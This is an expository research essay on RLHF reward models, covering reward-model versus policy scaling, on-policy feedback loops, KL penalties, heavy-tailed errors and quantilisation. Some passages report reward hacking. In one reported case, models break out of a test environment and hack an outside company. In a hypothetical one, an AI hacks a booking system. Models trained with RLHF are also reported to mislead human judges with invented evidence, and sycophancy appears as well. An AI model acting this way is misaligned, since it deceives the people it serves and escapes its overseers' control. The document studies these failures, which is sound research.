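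A third difference is how much each side learns from limited data. Swamy and colleagues trained reward models and DPO policies on the same comparisons of Reddit summaries, starting from the same checkpoint. They then had the DPO policy write 25 summaries for each prompt, ranked them with the reward model, and used the top and bottom ones for another round of DPO. The policy's summaries improved, according to GPT-4o, without any new human judgements, so the reward model had learned something from the comparisons that the policy had not.

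They explain the advantage by arguing that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, so learning a good judge takes less data than learning a good writer. If this is right, the advantage should vanish when judging is as hard as writing. They tested this with summaries of only two words, and the extra round added at most about one percentage point. They also tried a reward that counts the words a summary shares with a human-written reference, which a judge could predict well only by memorising the references. Here the extra round added nothing.

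Razin and colleagues doubt that the rewards implied by a policy tend to be less accurate than a separate reward model's because generating answers is hard, since their own model learned to judge answers without learning to generate them. They attribute the gap to the policy's dependence on exact wording. Raising the implied reward of one response may leave a paraphrase's reward unchanged or even lower it. On either explanation, a separate reward model usually learns more from the same comparisons, so better reward learning doesn't have to improve the reward model and the optimiser equally.

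### How far reward models improve with the base model

Wang and colleagues trained preference models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on up to 15 million pairs of Stack Exchange answers. They measured how scale affected results on three kinds of test.

Models of every size improved steadily with more data on tests that used answers with planted errors or well-written answers that missed the point. On questions with a known correct answer, the smallest model did not improve on any test, while the largest improved on all of them. More data did not improve results on tests of subjective preference, where the 72-billion-parameter model was hardly better than the 7-billion-parameter one.

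They then trained the two larger models further on about 7,000 human comparisons. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each model chose the better response, corrected for length and formatting. Guessing would score 50%.

| Test | 7 billion parameters | 72 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions (MMLU-Pro) | 66.5 | 75.0 |
| Computer code (RM-Bench) | 61.0 | 69.3 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 71.6 | 77.2 |
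| Polished but wrong or off-topic answers (OffsetBias) | 86.6 | 89.8 |
| People's votes between chatbot answers (Chatbot Arena) | 64.9 | 66.7 |

The larger model gained more than eight points on knowledge and code, but less than two on people's votes. Disagreement between people probably explains part of the difference. The contractors who ranked responses for InstructGPT often disagreed with each other, and the voters on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots, may well disagree more.

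Wang and colleagues also blame style, because some subjective tests favour long, heavily formatted answers and their models relied on such features less as they grew. Early in training, a model was right on 82% of the pairs in which people preferred the longer answer, but on 57% of those in which they preferred the shorter one. Its accuracy then rose gradually on the pairs where the shorter answer was preferred and held steady on the others. After a correction for style, the largest model did beat the 7-billion-parameter one on the human-labelled tests, but more training data still didn't help.

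These results support the claim that reward models gain from a better base model, though the gain depends on what they are scoring. The reward model may well improve as much as the policy when it scores correctness, but on matters of taste, a larger policy may learn to write more appealing answers without the reward model getting much better at predicting which ones people would really prefer.

A larger reward model can perform worse than a smaller one. *RM-R1* (2025) cites two families of single-score reward models in which the 7- and 8-billion-parameter versions beat the 20- and 27-billion-parameter versions. Among the paper's own reward models, which write out their reasoning before giving a judgment, larger models gained more from training, though this trend rests on only three model sizes.

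A judge's accuracy on a fixed test also doesn't determine how useful it is as a source of reward. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a large judge on Reddit votes between short stories and used it as a gold reward model. They trained smaller judges to copy its verdicts, then trained policies to write stories that the smaller judges preferred. At every size, judges that reasoned before answering matched the gold model more often than verdict-only judges did. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy trained with the verdict-only judge reached a higher peak rating from the gold model. In a separate experiment, a reasoning judge's checkpoint with 79.2% accuracy was a better source of reward than a later checkpoint with 82.3%.

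The gold model also gave only verdicts, which may have favoured judges that did the same. When Raychev and colleagues had a different model compare the stories, it preferred those from the verdict-only side in just 42 of 80 cases. Even so, developers can't assume that a reward model is harder to exploit because its test accuracy has risen.

### The case that judging stays ahead

The judge might stay ahead even if both sides benefit from the same advances. Jan Leike, the first author of the 2018 research programme on reward modelling, gives an example in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. If a language model writes an entire code base, a human reviewer will probably miss subtle bugs. But if a second model points out a possible bug, checking whether it is real is much easier than finding it. Leike's talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* applies the same idea to scalable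 oversight. Evaluating should already be easier than generating, and help from an AI system makes it easier still.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued for this at more length in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024). Many results in computer science suggest that checking a solution is easier than finding one. People find it much easier to criticise outcomes than to bring them about, and young children know what they want long before they are good at getting it. Millidge adds that a judge can give a low score to anything it is unsure about and usually lose little, while a policy has to handle uncertainty well to achieve anything.

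Millidge also argues that judging must be easy because a reward model is often just a small layer on top of a language model. This argument is less convincing because the layer relies on what the language model has computed about the response, so a good reward model may still need a very capable language model underneath.

A developer can also use more computation for the judge than for the policy. This can be practical because the judge is needed only during training, while the policy runs every time someone uses the product. In the story-writing experiments, Raychev and colleagues paired a 4-billion-parameter policy with verdict-only judges of different sizes. Enlarging the judge from 4 to 14 billion parameters raised the policy's peak rating from 1488 to 1719 Elo points. Doubling the size of the policy and keeping the smaller judge raised it to 1736, only slightly more.

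Larger reward models have helped less in other experiments. Interconnects' 2024 *RLHF roundup* describes training a 13-billion-parameter policy with a 70-billion-parameter reward model, which improved some benchmarks but not others. When Swamy and colleagues used best-of-n to choose summaries, reward models much larger than the policy did not visibly improve the results, and much smaller ones did almost as well. This fits the idea that judging summaries is easy, but it also means extra computation won't always produce a better reward model.

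The designer can also choose a weaker policy. A laboratory with a very capable pretrained model could use it as the judge and train a smaller model against it, but users would then get the smaller model.

The main weakness of this argument is that it concerns typical responses, whereas an optimiser searches for responses that the reward model badly overrates. A reward model can be much better at judging than the policy is at writing and still badly overrate a few responses. Millidge similarly concedes in a 2024 essay that a reward model that generalises well could still have weaknesses that a policy would find, especially if the policy is much more powerful than the reward model and optimises against it without a restraint such as a KL penalty. Millidge thought that such a difference in power was typical of systems at the time.

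### Where each side gets its information

In August 2026 Millidge returned to the subject and was less optimistic, arguing that the policy has more information to learn from than the reward model. A policy can generate as many responses as the computing budget allows and get a score for every one. A reward model depends on people to decide whether borderline responses are what they want, and the supply of those decisions is limited. This difference would remain even if the two models had the same size and computation. Millidge therefore expects adversarial training of reward models to help for a while and then fail once optimisation is strong enough.

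The human rankings used to train a reward model can contain very little information. If the contractors for InstructGPT had ranked nine responses for each of their 33,000 prompts, each ranking would carry at most 18.5 bits, because nine responses can be ranked in 9! ways. The whole set would come to at most about 76 kilobytes.

The policy's endless supply of scores provides information about the reward model, but, as Swamy and colleagues point out, sampling and scoring more responses can't create new information about human preferences. The policy can keep learning what the reward model scores highly, including responses it scores highly by mistake, long after the information in the preference data is exhausted. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives a formal counterpart, in which the number of comparisons limits the achievable gain in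 true reward however far the policy moves.

The argument is strong for unlimited optimisation, but there are reasons to think current systems are some way from that point. Reward models learn about human values from pretraining text, which is full of discussion of what people care about, so human comparisons mostly have to select and adjust what the model already represents. Millidge concedes that each human judgement may generalise much further than each score the policy receives.

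Some judges can also learn from labels produced by programs, which can check as many answers in mathematics and physics as the developer likes. The judge in *LM as RM* learned from such verifiable rewards, and policies trained on its comparisons did better than those trained with ordinary reward models, even on instruction-following tasks that no program can check. This suggests that some skill in judging carries over from tasks with unlimited labels, though it is less clear that a judge could learn people's tastes this way.

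Many failures don't involve missing information. Millidge discusses an incident at OpenAI in which models given an apparently impossible task broke out of their test environment and hacked an outside company that might have had the answers. Any reasonable model judge would have called this wrong if asked, but the reward came from a check that ignored how the models got their answers.

### Shared blind spots

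A reward model becomes less reliable as the policy's responses move away from the data the reward model was trained on. In *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, Shi, Huang and colleagues address this by alternately improving the policy and the reward model without collecting new human judgements, which may be scarce. But if both models make the same mistake, the process is unlikely to reveal it.

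The 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* treats this as a general danger of repeatedly training a policy against an evaluator and then revising the evaluator. According to the survey, the two often end up sharing blind spots instead of eliminating them. A likely reason is that developers can only correct the errors they notice, so the policy keeps earning reward for errors that get a high score from the reward model and look good to the people checking it. The survey adds that when an AI model supplies the preference judgements, the reward inherits that model's blind spots too.

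Starting the policy and the judge from the same checkpoint could make this worse. Suppose the policy gives a wrong answer 10% of the time, and the judge misses 10% of wrong answers in general. If the judge's misses are unrelated to the policy's errors, 1% of all answers are wrong answers that the judge misses. But if the two models have learned so many of the same falsehoods that the judge misses 80% of this policy's errors, the figure rises to 8%, and testing the judge on other models' answers would not reveal the increase.

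A judge built on a different pretrained model should share fewer errors with the policy, although models trained on similar text probably have many mistakes in common. The survey doesn't estimate how often models share blind spots. It reports that repeatedly retraining the reward model can reduce overoptimisation, depending on how developers update it and which data they carry over.

### The weakest step

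There is good evidence that the same advances improve both reward models and policies. The two share base models and training methods, and reward models built on larger language models usually judge facts, code and mathematics better. Stronger policies will therefore probably be available by the time a better reward model is.

The weakest step in this argument is the conclusion that the reward model can't get ahead of the policy. The policy-reward identity doesn't establish this, because the identity holds at an ideal optimum that training may not reach, and because a model can judge answers that it can't produce. In the experiments on summaries and on stories, the reward model contained information that the policy had not yet learned. A developer can also use the better base model for the reward model and not for the policy.

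Developers have a commercial reason to avoid that choice, because customers pay for the policy. The technical obstacle is most serious for subjective tasks, where larger base models have improved the judge least and human judgements are hardest to replace. Some developers have also deliberately linked the judge to the policy. DeepSeek uses the policy itself to judge answers to hard-to-verify tasks, so it can't strengthen the judge without changing the policy.

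## The view that the reward model need only be right near the current policy

In a 2023 exchange with Adam Gleave, Ryan Greenblatt objected to Gleave and McLean's claim that RLHF depends on a robust reward model. He argued that the adversarial relationship between the optimiser and the reward model matters less if no reward model is ever optimised against without limit. If people keep judging what the policy currently produces, and engineers keep refitting the reward model to those judgements, the reward model only has to rank the current policy's responses well enough until the next update. It can be badly wrong about responses that the policy never gives.

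Greenblatt accepted that any particular reward model would fail under enough optimisation. But each new batch of judgements lets the developer optimise a little further, so the developer never has to optimise hard against any one version. On this view, a fragile reward model means the developer needs more human labels, but it doesn't make the final policy misaligned. Greenblatt expected the number of labels to stay manageable, because larger models seemed to need fewer and developers have commercial reasons to reduce the number further.

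### How the loop corrects the reward model

*On-policy feedback* means fresh human judgements of what the current policy produces. A developer who relies on it repeats four steps:

1. Train the policy against the current reward model for a limited time.
2. Sample responses from the new policy and ask people to compare them.
3. Refit the reward model to the new comparisons, usually together with the old ones.
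4. Resume training against the refitted reward model.

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, give a short derivation that explains why accuracy near the current policy can be enough. Let A(y) be the proxy reward of response y minus the policy's average proxy reward. A small training step changes the probability of y by roughly η × π(y) × A(y), where η is the size of the step. Multiplying each change by the true reward R(y) and adding them up gives

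change in true reward ≈ η × Σ π(y) A(y) R(y) = η × Cov(r, R)

where the covariance is over the policy's own responses. A small step therefore raises the true reward if the proxy and the true reward are positively correlated on what the policy currently produces.

The earlier one-in-10,000 flaw has a true reward of −5 and a proxy reward of 10, while the other responses are scored correctly and their rewards have a variance of 1. If the flaw appears in a fraction p of responses and the other responses stay the same, the covariance is (1 − p)(1 − 50p). For the starting policy this is 0.995, so the first steps of training help almost as much as they would without the flaw. The covariance reaches zero when the flaw appears in 2% of responses, and above that share training lowers the true reward.

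The same training also makes the flaw easier to find. A sample of 1,000 responses from the starting policy contains 0.1 flawed ones on average, so labellers would probably miss it. At the 1.3% share calculated earlier for β = 2, the same size of sample contains about 13, and labellers can mark those down before the true reward starts to fall. If the developer waited until the flaw reached the 57% share for β = 1, labellers would find it at once, but the policy would already be worse than the starting one.

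In an early experiment, Christiano and colleagues tested what happens when the reward model gets no fresh feedback. They normally collected comparisons throughout training, at a decreasing rate, but here they used only comparisons gathered at the start. In the video game *Pong*, some of the resulting agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events. Human error can't explain the failure, because the labels came from the game's real score. The reward model had learned only part of the goal from early play, and nobody corrected it when the agent's behaviour changed. The researchers concluded that human feedback has to be intertwined with reinforcement learning.

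### How many labels the loop needs

Gleave agreed with much of this. If the policy is the end product, the reward model's robustness doesn't matter in itself, as long as the feedback has produced a good policy. The disagreement was mostly about how many labels this would take. Gleave thought the number might grow linearly with the difficulty of the problem if the reward model generalised well from each correction, or exponentially if people had to correct most exploits one by one.

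The difference could be large. Suppose a reward model overrates harmful answers in unusual styles, and a style is a combination of ten yes-or-no features, such as whether the answer is in capitals or full of emoji, which gives 1,024 possible styles. The developer needs only ten corrections if each one teaches the reward model to ignore one feature, but about a thousand if each one fixes only the exact style that people saw. With twenty features, the numbers are twenty and about a million. Gleave remarked that in the second, exponential case, developers might as well drop the reward model and train the policy directly on human judgements.

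Gleave was pessimistic because of the record of adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that fool a model and train it on them with corrected labels. With practical amounts of computation, this makes models more robust but still leaves them vulnerable. The loop is a kind of implicit adversarial training, and Gleave saw no reason for it to do better. Greenblatt replied that it doesn't have to, because the reward model only has to be mostly right, on average, about one actual policy, while adversarial training aims at a model that withstands any attack.

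Later work on label efficiency favours Greenblatt, at least for average performance. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) updated the reward model and the policy as human choices arrived. Their algorithm also modelled the reward model's uncertainty and searched for informative comparisons. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it matched ordinary RLHF trained on a fixed set of 200,000 labels. They expect the advantage to grow, so that a million labels would match a billion, but that extrapolates far beyond the number they used. The result also doesn't show how many labels it takes to remove rare exploits, which might barely affect average performance.

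*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) also gives this view some theoretical support. Its algorithm chooses comparisons that reduce uncertainty about the reward differences most relevant to improving the policy. Li and Yan bound the total regret, the performance lost over T rounds of learning, by a quantity that grows as T^((β+1)/(β+2)), where β is a positive setting that balances reward against the shift in the policy's responses. With β = 1 the bound grows as T^(2/3), so eight times as many rounds halve the bound on the average loss per round. As far as Li and Yan know, this is the first such algorithm whose regret grows only polynomially in all the model's parameters.

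This shows that exponential growth isn't inevitable in a multi-armed bandit, which treats the possible responses as a list of separate options. A language model has an astronomical number of possible responses, so in practice the outcome still depends on how far a correction to one response carries over to similar ones.

### Whether people can keep up

Even if only a modest number of labels is needed, they can arrive too late. Gleave expected developers to collect fresh judgements, but not quickly enough, or enough of them, to stop the policy from exploiting the reward model first. This was less of a constraint in 2017, when the contractors for Christiano and colleagues took three to five seconds to compare two clips. At the US minimum wage, 5,000 labels cost about $36, not much more than the $25 spent on computing for the same run.

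Expert work takes much longer to judge. Ye and Benton used up to about 100,000 expert scores when they trained a policy on those scores directly. At ten minutes each, that many scores would take one person about 16,700 hours, or more than eight years of full-time work. A twentyfold reduction would bring this down to about 830 hours, which a small team could manage.

Gleave was most worried about training that takes a policy beyond human ability. Much of RLHF seems to bring out skills that the pretrained model already has, which takes relatively few training steps. Teaching a new skill takes far more, and each additional step gives the policy another chance to exploit the reward model. Greenblatt doubted that the distinction between bringing out skills and teaching them would matter much. Predicting human writing well probably requires a model to be smarter than the people who wrote it, so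 bringing out existing skills might be enough to reach superhuman performance.

Since then, much of the progress on new skills has come from verifiable rewards, so Gleave's concern applies mainly to open-ended tasks.

Gleave also proposed a way to prevent the policy from keeping what it learned from a faulty reward model. The developer trains the policy against the current reward model, collects human judgements of the result and refits the reward model, then returns the policy to its last checkpoint and repeats the training with the corrected reward. The developer can repeat these steps until people approve of the result, and only then keeps the new policy. Gleave expected this to use many more labels than the ordinary loop, and suggested measuring the difference to estimate how much poor robustness matters.

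The reason for rolling back is that a later penalty may not remove a bad behaviour, and could even train the policy to hide it better. Greenblatt didn't see what safety benefit rollback had beyond label efficiency, partly because the two disagree about whether exploiting a reward model is dangerous at all.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested a method similar to rollback. They trained a 410-million-parameter policy for four rounds, using reward models of 70 and 160 million parameters. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model replaced human labellers and supplied fresh comparisons on 1,000 instructions. Overoptimisation shrank from round to round, as Greenblatt's view predicts, but a small amount remained after four rounds in every variant. For most variants, the gains diminished after the third round.

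Refitting the reward model to the comparisons from all rounds worked much better than using only the latest ones. Restarting the policy from its original checkpoint in each round was robust, though it limited how far the policy could improve. Policies that continued from a later point often failed to recover from early overoptimisation. This supports Gleave's concern that correcting the reward model doesn't necessarily correct the policy. However, the models are tiny by current standards, and four rounds is a short test of a process meant to continue throughout training.

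### Training to the point of overoptimisation

Ye and Benton tested the loop on larger models and two tasks that no program can mark. Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, wrote short stories of about 1,000 words. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for the first experiment in an AI alignment project. A stronger model stood in for the human expert and gave detailed feedback and a score. The proxy reward came from a judge built on the same model as the policy.

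Ye and Benton first trained each policy directly on the expert's scores, which raised the average score by 39 points for stories and 18 points for plans. They treated these gains as the maximum and measured how much of each gain a policy could recover with fewer expert judgements.

In one version of the loop, the policy trained for 50 steps and the expert then scored 100 fresh responses. If the score had dropped by at least one standard deviation, the expert gave more feedback, which a language model turned into a new rubric for the judge. Otherwise, training continued. Other versions fine-tuned the judge on the expert's feedback at fixed intervals of 250 to 800 steps.

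| How the judge learned from the expert | Stories: share of gain recovered | Plans: share of gain recovered |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 8% | 39% |
| New rubrics | up to 35% | about 35% |
| Fine-tuning, smaller batches of feedback | about 80% | 100% |
| Fine-tuning, larger batches of feedback | 100% | 100% |

For stories, fine-tuning recovered about 80% of the gain with up to 20 times fewer expert judgements than direct training. It recovered the full gain with three times fewer judgements for stories and ten times fewer for plans. This is good evidence that a proxy can replace most expert judgements if the developer keeps correcting it.

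New rubrics worked less well. They produced nearly all their improvement in the first round, and for plans they did no better than a judge with no feedback. After the policy had trained against the first judge, even a judge with fresh feedback generally agreed with the expert less than the first had at the start. Ye and Benton tracked the expert's score closely because they found overoptimisation difficult to reverse.

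The comparison most relevant to Greenblatt's argument fine-tuned the judge in two ways on the same amount of expert data. The judge that learned the expert's full reasoning stayed useful for hundreds of steps, but the one that learned only to predict the score led to overoptimisation within 200 steps in every round. Each update brought its scores back into line with the expert's, and the policy then quickly found new errors. This second judge resembles a standard reward model, so the ordinary loop may need very frequent labels, though it may need far fewer if people explain their judgements.

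The study also shows that local agreement does not guarantee improvement throughout training. In some later rounds, the judge's scores correlated positively with the expert's, yet the expert's score fell during training. The covariance formula describes one small step, and the correlation can change as the policy moves. Measuring the correlation cleanly took around 1,000 samples, so checking whether the reward model is still right takes substantial work. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, and their expert was a language model whose judgements were probably more consistent than those of real experts.

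A developer might also try to keep the reward model up to date without collecting new human judgements. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the reward model access to the policy's hidden states, the internal numbers that the policy computes as it processes a response. After each policy update, the method pairs the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt and treats the higher-scoring one as preferred. It uses these pairs to adjust a small part of the reward model, leaving the underlying language model unchanged.

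Huang and colleagues tested this with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy on AlpacaEval 2, an automated comparison of chatbot answers. After correction for length, the policy's win rate was 34.5%, compared with 28.4% when the reward model was fixed and 31.0% when it was updated without the hidden states. For summaries by a smaller policy, the win rate rose from 75.3% to 81.6%. The reward model's accuracy on a separate test of preferences also rose, from 72.3% to 78.6% in the Llama experiment.

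These gains suggest that a reward model can adapt usefully to a changing policy with little extra effort. But the method has no outside source of correction. If the reward model gives its highest score to a flawed response, the next update labels that response as preferred and reinforces the mistake. The method may reduce the number of human labels a developer needs, but it can't replace having people review the policy's new responses and reject the bad ones.

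### When people judge wrongly

Greenblatt's argument explicitly assumes that people recognise bad responses. Greenblatt regarded the possibility that a policy might fool people as a separate problem from the robustness of AI systems. That possibility is also the main limit on what collecting more labels can achieve.

The Google DeepMind researcher Anca Dragan (2024), in *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, describes a user who asks an AI system to book a table at a full restaurant. The AI hacks the booking system and replaces another customer's name with the user's. The user sees the reservation but not the hack, and gives a thumbs-up. The AI could also get a thumbs-up by persuading the user to want a different restaurant. Dragan adds that people may prefer a convincing answer to an accurate one on a subject they don't know, or reward a response that feeds an addiction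 they would rather be rid of.

Random mistakes are much less serious than systematic ones like these. If each judge independently picks the worse of two responses 30% of the time, a majority of 11 judges picks it only 8% of the time. If the worse response is so persuasive that each judge picks it 60% of the time, the majority picks it 75% of the time, and adding judges makes the result worse. Similarly, Dragan points out that tracking a reward model's uncertainty can stop it from prematurely rewarding features that merely accompany good answers, but doesn't correct systematically biased feedback.

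Dragan also describes harmful features that never appear in training. If nothing in training leads the policy to use a harmful shortcut, people cannot penalise the shortcut, and the policy may first use it after deployment. On-policy feedback covers the policy's responses to the training prompts, so it helps with this only if those prompts resemble the ones used later.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training makes people's judgements worse. They trained one language model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs, and asked 45 people to judge whether the outputs were correct. The judges had three minutes per question and could consult the passage, which was about 5,000 tokens long. They had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own test cases.

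For the questions, Wen and colleagues used two reward models, one trained on judgements on the same task and one trained on Chatbot Arena votes. For the programs, the reward was whether the code passed the two simplest tests, which imitated the simple checks people ran in a pilot study. Training barely changed how often the outputs were correct, but people approved them more often.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs approved, before training | Wrong outputs approved, after training |
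|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models supported wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and wrote faulty programs that passed the judges' own tests. With the task-specific reward model, people's overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than chance. Wen and colleagues didn't refit the rewards during training, so they didn't test the effect of refitting. But fresh labels from these judges under the same time limits would probably have made the reward model worse.

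Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll have since argued in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts) that much of the effect may come from errors in the training set-up. In the question-answering task, the code cut the passages so short that, by GPT-4o's assessment, 86 to 88% of examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward models were given the question, the possible answers and the policy's argument, but not the passage. Because the policy usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward models couldn't check the one it gave, the main thing left to reward was a persuasive argument.

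The three critics repeated the training for the Chatbot Arena reward model with the full passage available to both models. They also used a newer policy model and asked it to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original policy had stayed close to 50%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the proxy reward rose. They did not repeat the human study or retrain the models for the other two settings. They report that Wen and colleagues defended the limited information as a realistic imitation of human evaluation.

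The criticism greatly weakens the experiment as evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people, but people still approved these models' wrong answers more often after training. Together, the two sets of results suggest that training favours correct answers when the policy can find them and the judge can check them. When checking is impractical, on-policy feedback may reward whatever looks right.

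The ICLR Blogposts critics accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in deployed products. They attribute those cases to feedback from users rather than from paid annotators. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew fits this description, since its reward was based partly on users' ratings.

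## The view that the optimiser should be kept weak relative to the reward model

If new human judgements are too slow or expensive to collect, a developer can keep a flawed reward model and limit how hard the optimiser searches. This works if the search stops before it reaches responses on which the reward model's errors outweigh its information about quality.

The covariance formula for a small training step makes this condition precise. If the proxy reward is the true reward R plus an error Z, its covariance with the true reward is

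Cov(R + Z, R) = Var(R) + Cov(Z, R)

over the current policy's responses. Var(R) measures how much those responses differ in true quality. Cov(Z, R) is negative if the reward model tends to overrate bad responses. Training stops helping when the two terms cancel.

A better reward model allows a stronger search. In the best-of-n calculation with the one-in-10,000 flaw, the average true reward peaked at around 400 draws. If only one response in 100,000 had the flaw, the peak would come at around 3,000. The developer can't see the peak directly because the true reward is unknown, so the methods below limit something the developer can measure or set.

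### Early stopping and the KL penalty

The simplest method is early stopping, in which the developer periodically asks people to judge samples from the policy and keeps the checkpoint they rate highest. This protects average quality better than it prevents rare failures. At the 400-draw peak, best-of-n already returns the flaw about 4% of the time.

A KL penalty needs no extra judgements during training, but the developer has to choose its coefficient β. In the reinforcement learning experiments of Gao and colleagues, the penalty acted much like early stopping. Its effectiveness also depends on how much the reward model overrates a response. If the flaw has a proxy reward of 10, the best β is about 1.9, and the optimal policy has an average true reward of only 0.44. Best-of-n reaches almost 2.7 with the same reward model, because it uses only the ranking of responses. If the flaw scored 20,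 the best average under a KL penalty would fall to 0.18, while best-of-n would do as well as before.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the penalty can fail completely if the errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of an error larger than t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. Suppose this probability is 1/t³ under the starting policy, and a new policy raises it to 10/t by producing the most overrated responses more often.

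| Error size t | Probability of a larger error, starting policy | Probability, new policy | Gain in average proxy reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 15 | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.1% | 15 | 0.02 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10^18 | 0.001% | 15 | 0.0003 |

The gain stays the same while the divergence shrinks towards zero. With a larger number in place of 10, the policy could gain any amount of proxy reward with an arbitrarily small divergence. This doesn't work if the errors are light-tailed. If the probability of an error above t were e^(−t), a gain of 10 points at t = 1,000 would require a divergence of almost 10 nats.

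The new policy gives nearly the same responses as the old one, so its true reward hardly changes if the true reward is light-tailed. The new policy ends up with an enormous score but is no better than the starting policy. It can also be much worse if the harm done by rare responses is heavy-tailed, because by the same arithmetic a policy with a tiny KL divergence can then do a great deal of harm on average.

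The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think the reward and the divergence would more likely grow together under an ordinary penalty, which leaves room for real improvement. They worry more about set-ups that hold the divergence at a fixed target. The policy can then still raise its score by making its rare exploits more extreme, and it can sacrifice ordinary quality to stay within the target.

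They also proved that lowering β raises the true reward without limit if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward is light-tailed but has no upper limit. Independence is the doubtful condition. In one of their examples, the errors average zero at every level of quality, but only mediocre responses have any error. Very high scores then come almost entirely from mediocre responses, so selecting more strongly for high scores never raises the average true reward more than one standard deviation above its starting point.

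Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models to see which case applies in practice. The scores of 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model looked roughly normal, which suggests light-tailed errors. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The best one they found scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but the chat model was extraordinarily unlikely to write it. A model that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats from the chat model, and its average score would be only about 0.02 higher.

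This is reassuring about those two models, though the search covered only a tiny fraction of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences. It also doesn't explain why Gao and colleagues saw the true reward fall during training. Kwa and colleagues think the likely explanation is that errors and quality are not independent. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

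A developer can rule out heavy tails by capping the reward, but a cap causes errors when extreme outcomes matter. For example, a trading agent with capped rewards would have no reason to prefer a large loss to a huge one if both were beyond the cap.

### Choosing at random from the top 1%

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI risk, proposed a different limit called *quantilisation* (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015). A quantiliser starts from a distribution of actions that people trust, such as the actions a person would probably take. It ranks them by proxy reward and picks at random from the top fraction q. It imitates the trusted distribution when q = 1 and becomes an ordinary maximiser as q approaches 0.

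The safety guarantee has a short proof. Let D(a) be the probability of action a under the trusted distribution. Restricting the choice to the top fraction q multiplies the probability of an action there by at most 1/q, and reduces the probability of every other action to zero. So the quantiliser's probability Q(a) is never more than D(a)/q. If H(a) is the harm an action does, and is never negative, then

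Σ Q(a) H(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) H(a)

The expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the baseline. Suppose one action in a million loses $1 million, so sampling from the trusted distribution loses $1 per action on average. With q = 0.01, the quantiliser loses at most $100 per action on average. It reaches this limit only if every disastrous action is in the top 1%, in which case one choice in 10,000 is a disaster. If the ranking is unrelated to which actions are disastrous, the average loss stays at $1. A maximiser would lose $1 million every time if a disastrous action ranked first.

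For the one-in-10,000 flaw, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 returns a flawed response 1% of the time, however high it scores, and has an average true reward of 2.6. Best-of-100 also makes any response at most 100 times as likely, but its average true reward is 2.4. This fits another of Taylor's results, that no strategy with the same limit on how much more likely it can make a response earns more proxy reward than a quantiliser. A developer could approximate this quantiliser by sampling 1,000 responses and returning one of the top ten at random.

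The quantiliser's guarantee assumes that the proxy leaves out only harms. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines what happens when the proxy can also leave out benefits. Some trusted actions might then do great hidden good that offsets the great hidden harm of others. A quantiliser could drop the good actions and keep the harmful ones, so if hidden harm and hidden benefit are both unlimited, only pure imitation has a guarantee. If the harm is limited but the benefit isn't, the best guarantee comes from either imitation or full optimisation.

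Carey also tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks with a misleading proxy, using demonstrations by human players. In one, the proxy rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, although the real aim was to travel without falling. The quantilisers beat full optimisation on all three tasks, but they clearly beat plain imitation only on the hopping task, and only with q = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two, including a pinball game where the theoretical guarantee held. The quantilisers learned from a limited set of demonstrations, which the theory doesn't account for.

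Another weakness, which MIRI mentions, is that a quantiliser's guarantee weakens over repeated decisions. A quantiliser that applies q = 0.01 separately to three decisions in a row can make a harmful sequence a million times as likely as under the base distribution. To keep the original guarantee, it has to choose among whole plans.

### Penalising unfamiliar situations

Quantilisation limits how much more likely any one action can become. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) use a penalty that rises steeply when a policy makes rare situations much more common. They reason that designers choose a proxy because it tracks the goal in ordinary behaviour. In traffic, for instance, a higher average speed usually means shorter commutes. But a policy that maximises average speed can make self-driving cars block the on-ramps, so that motorway traffic flows freely while the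 cars behind them wait indefinitely.

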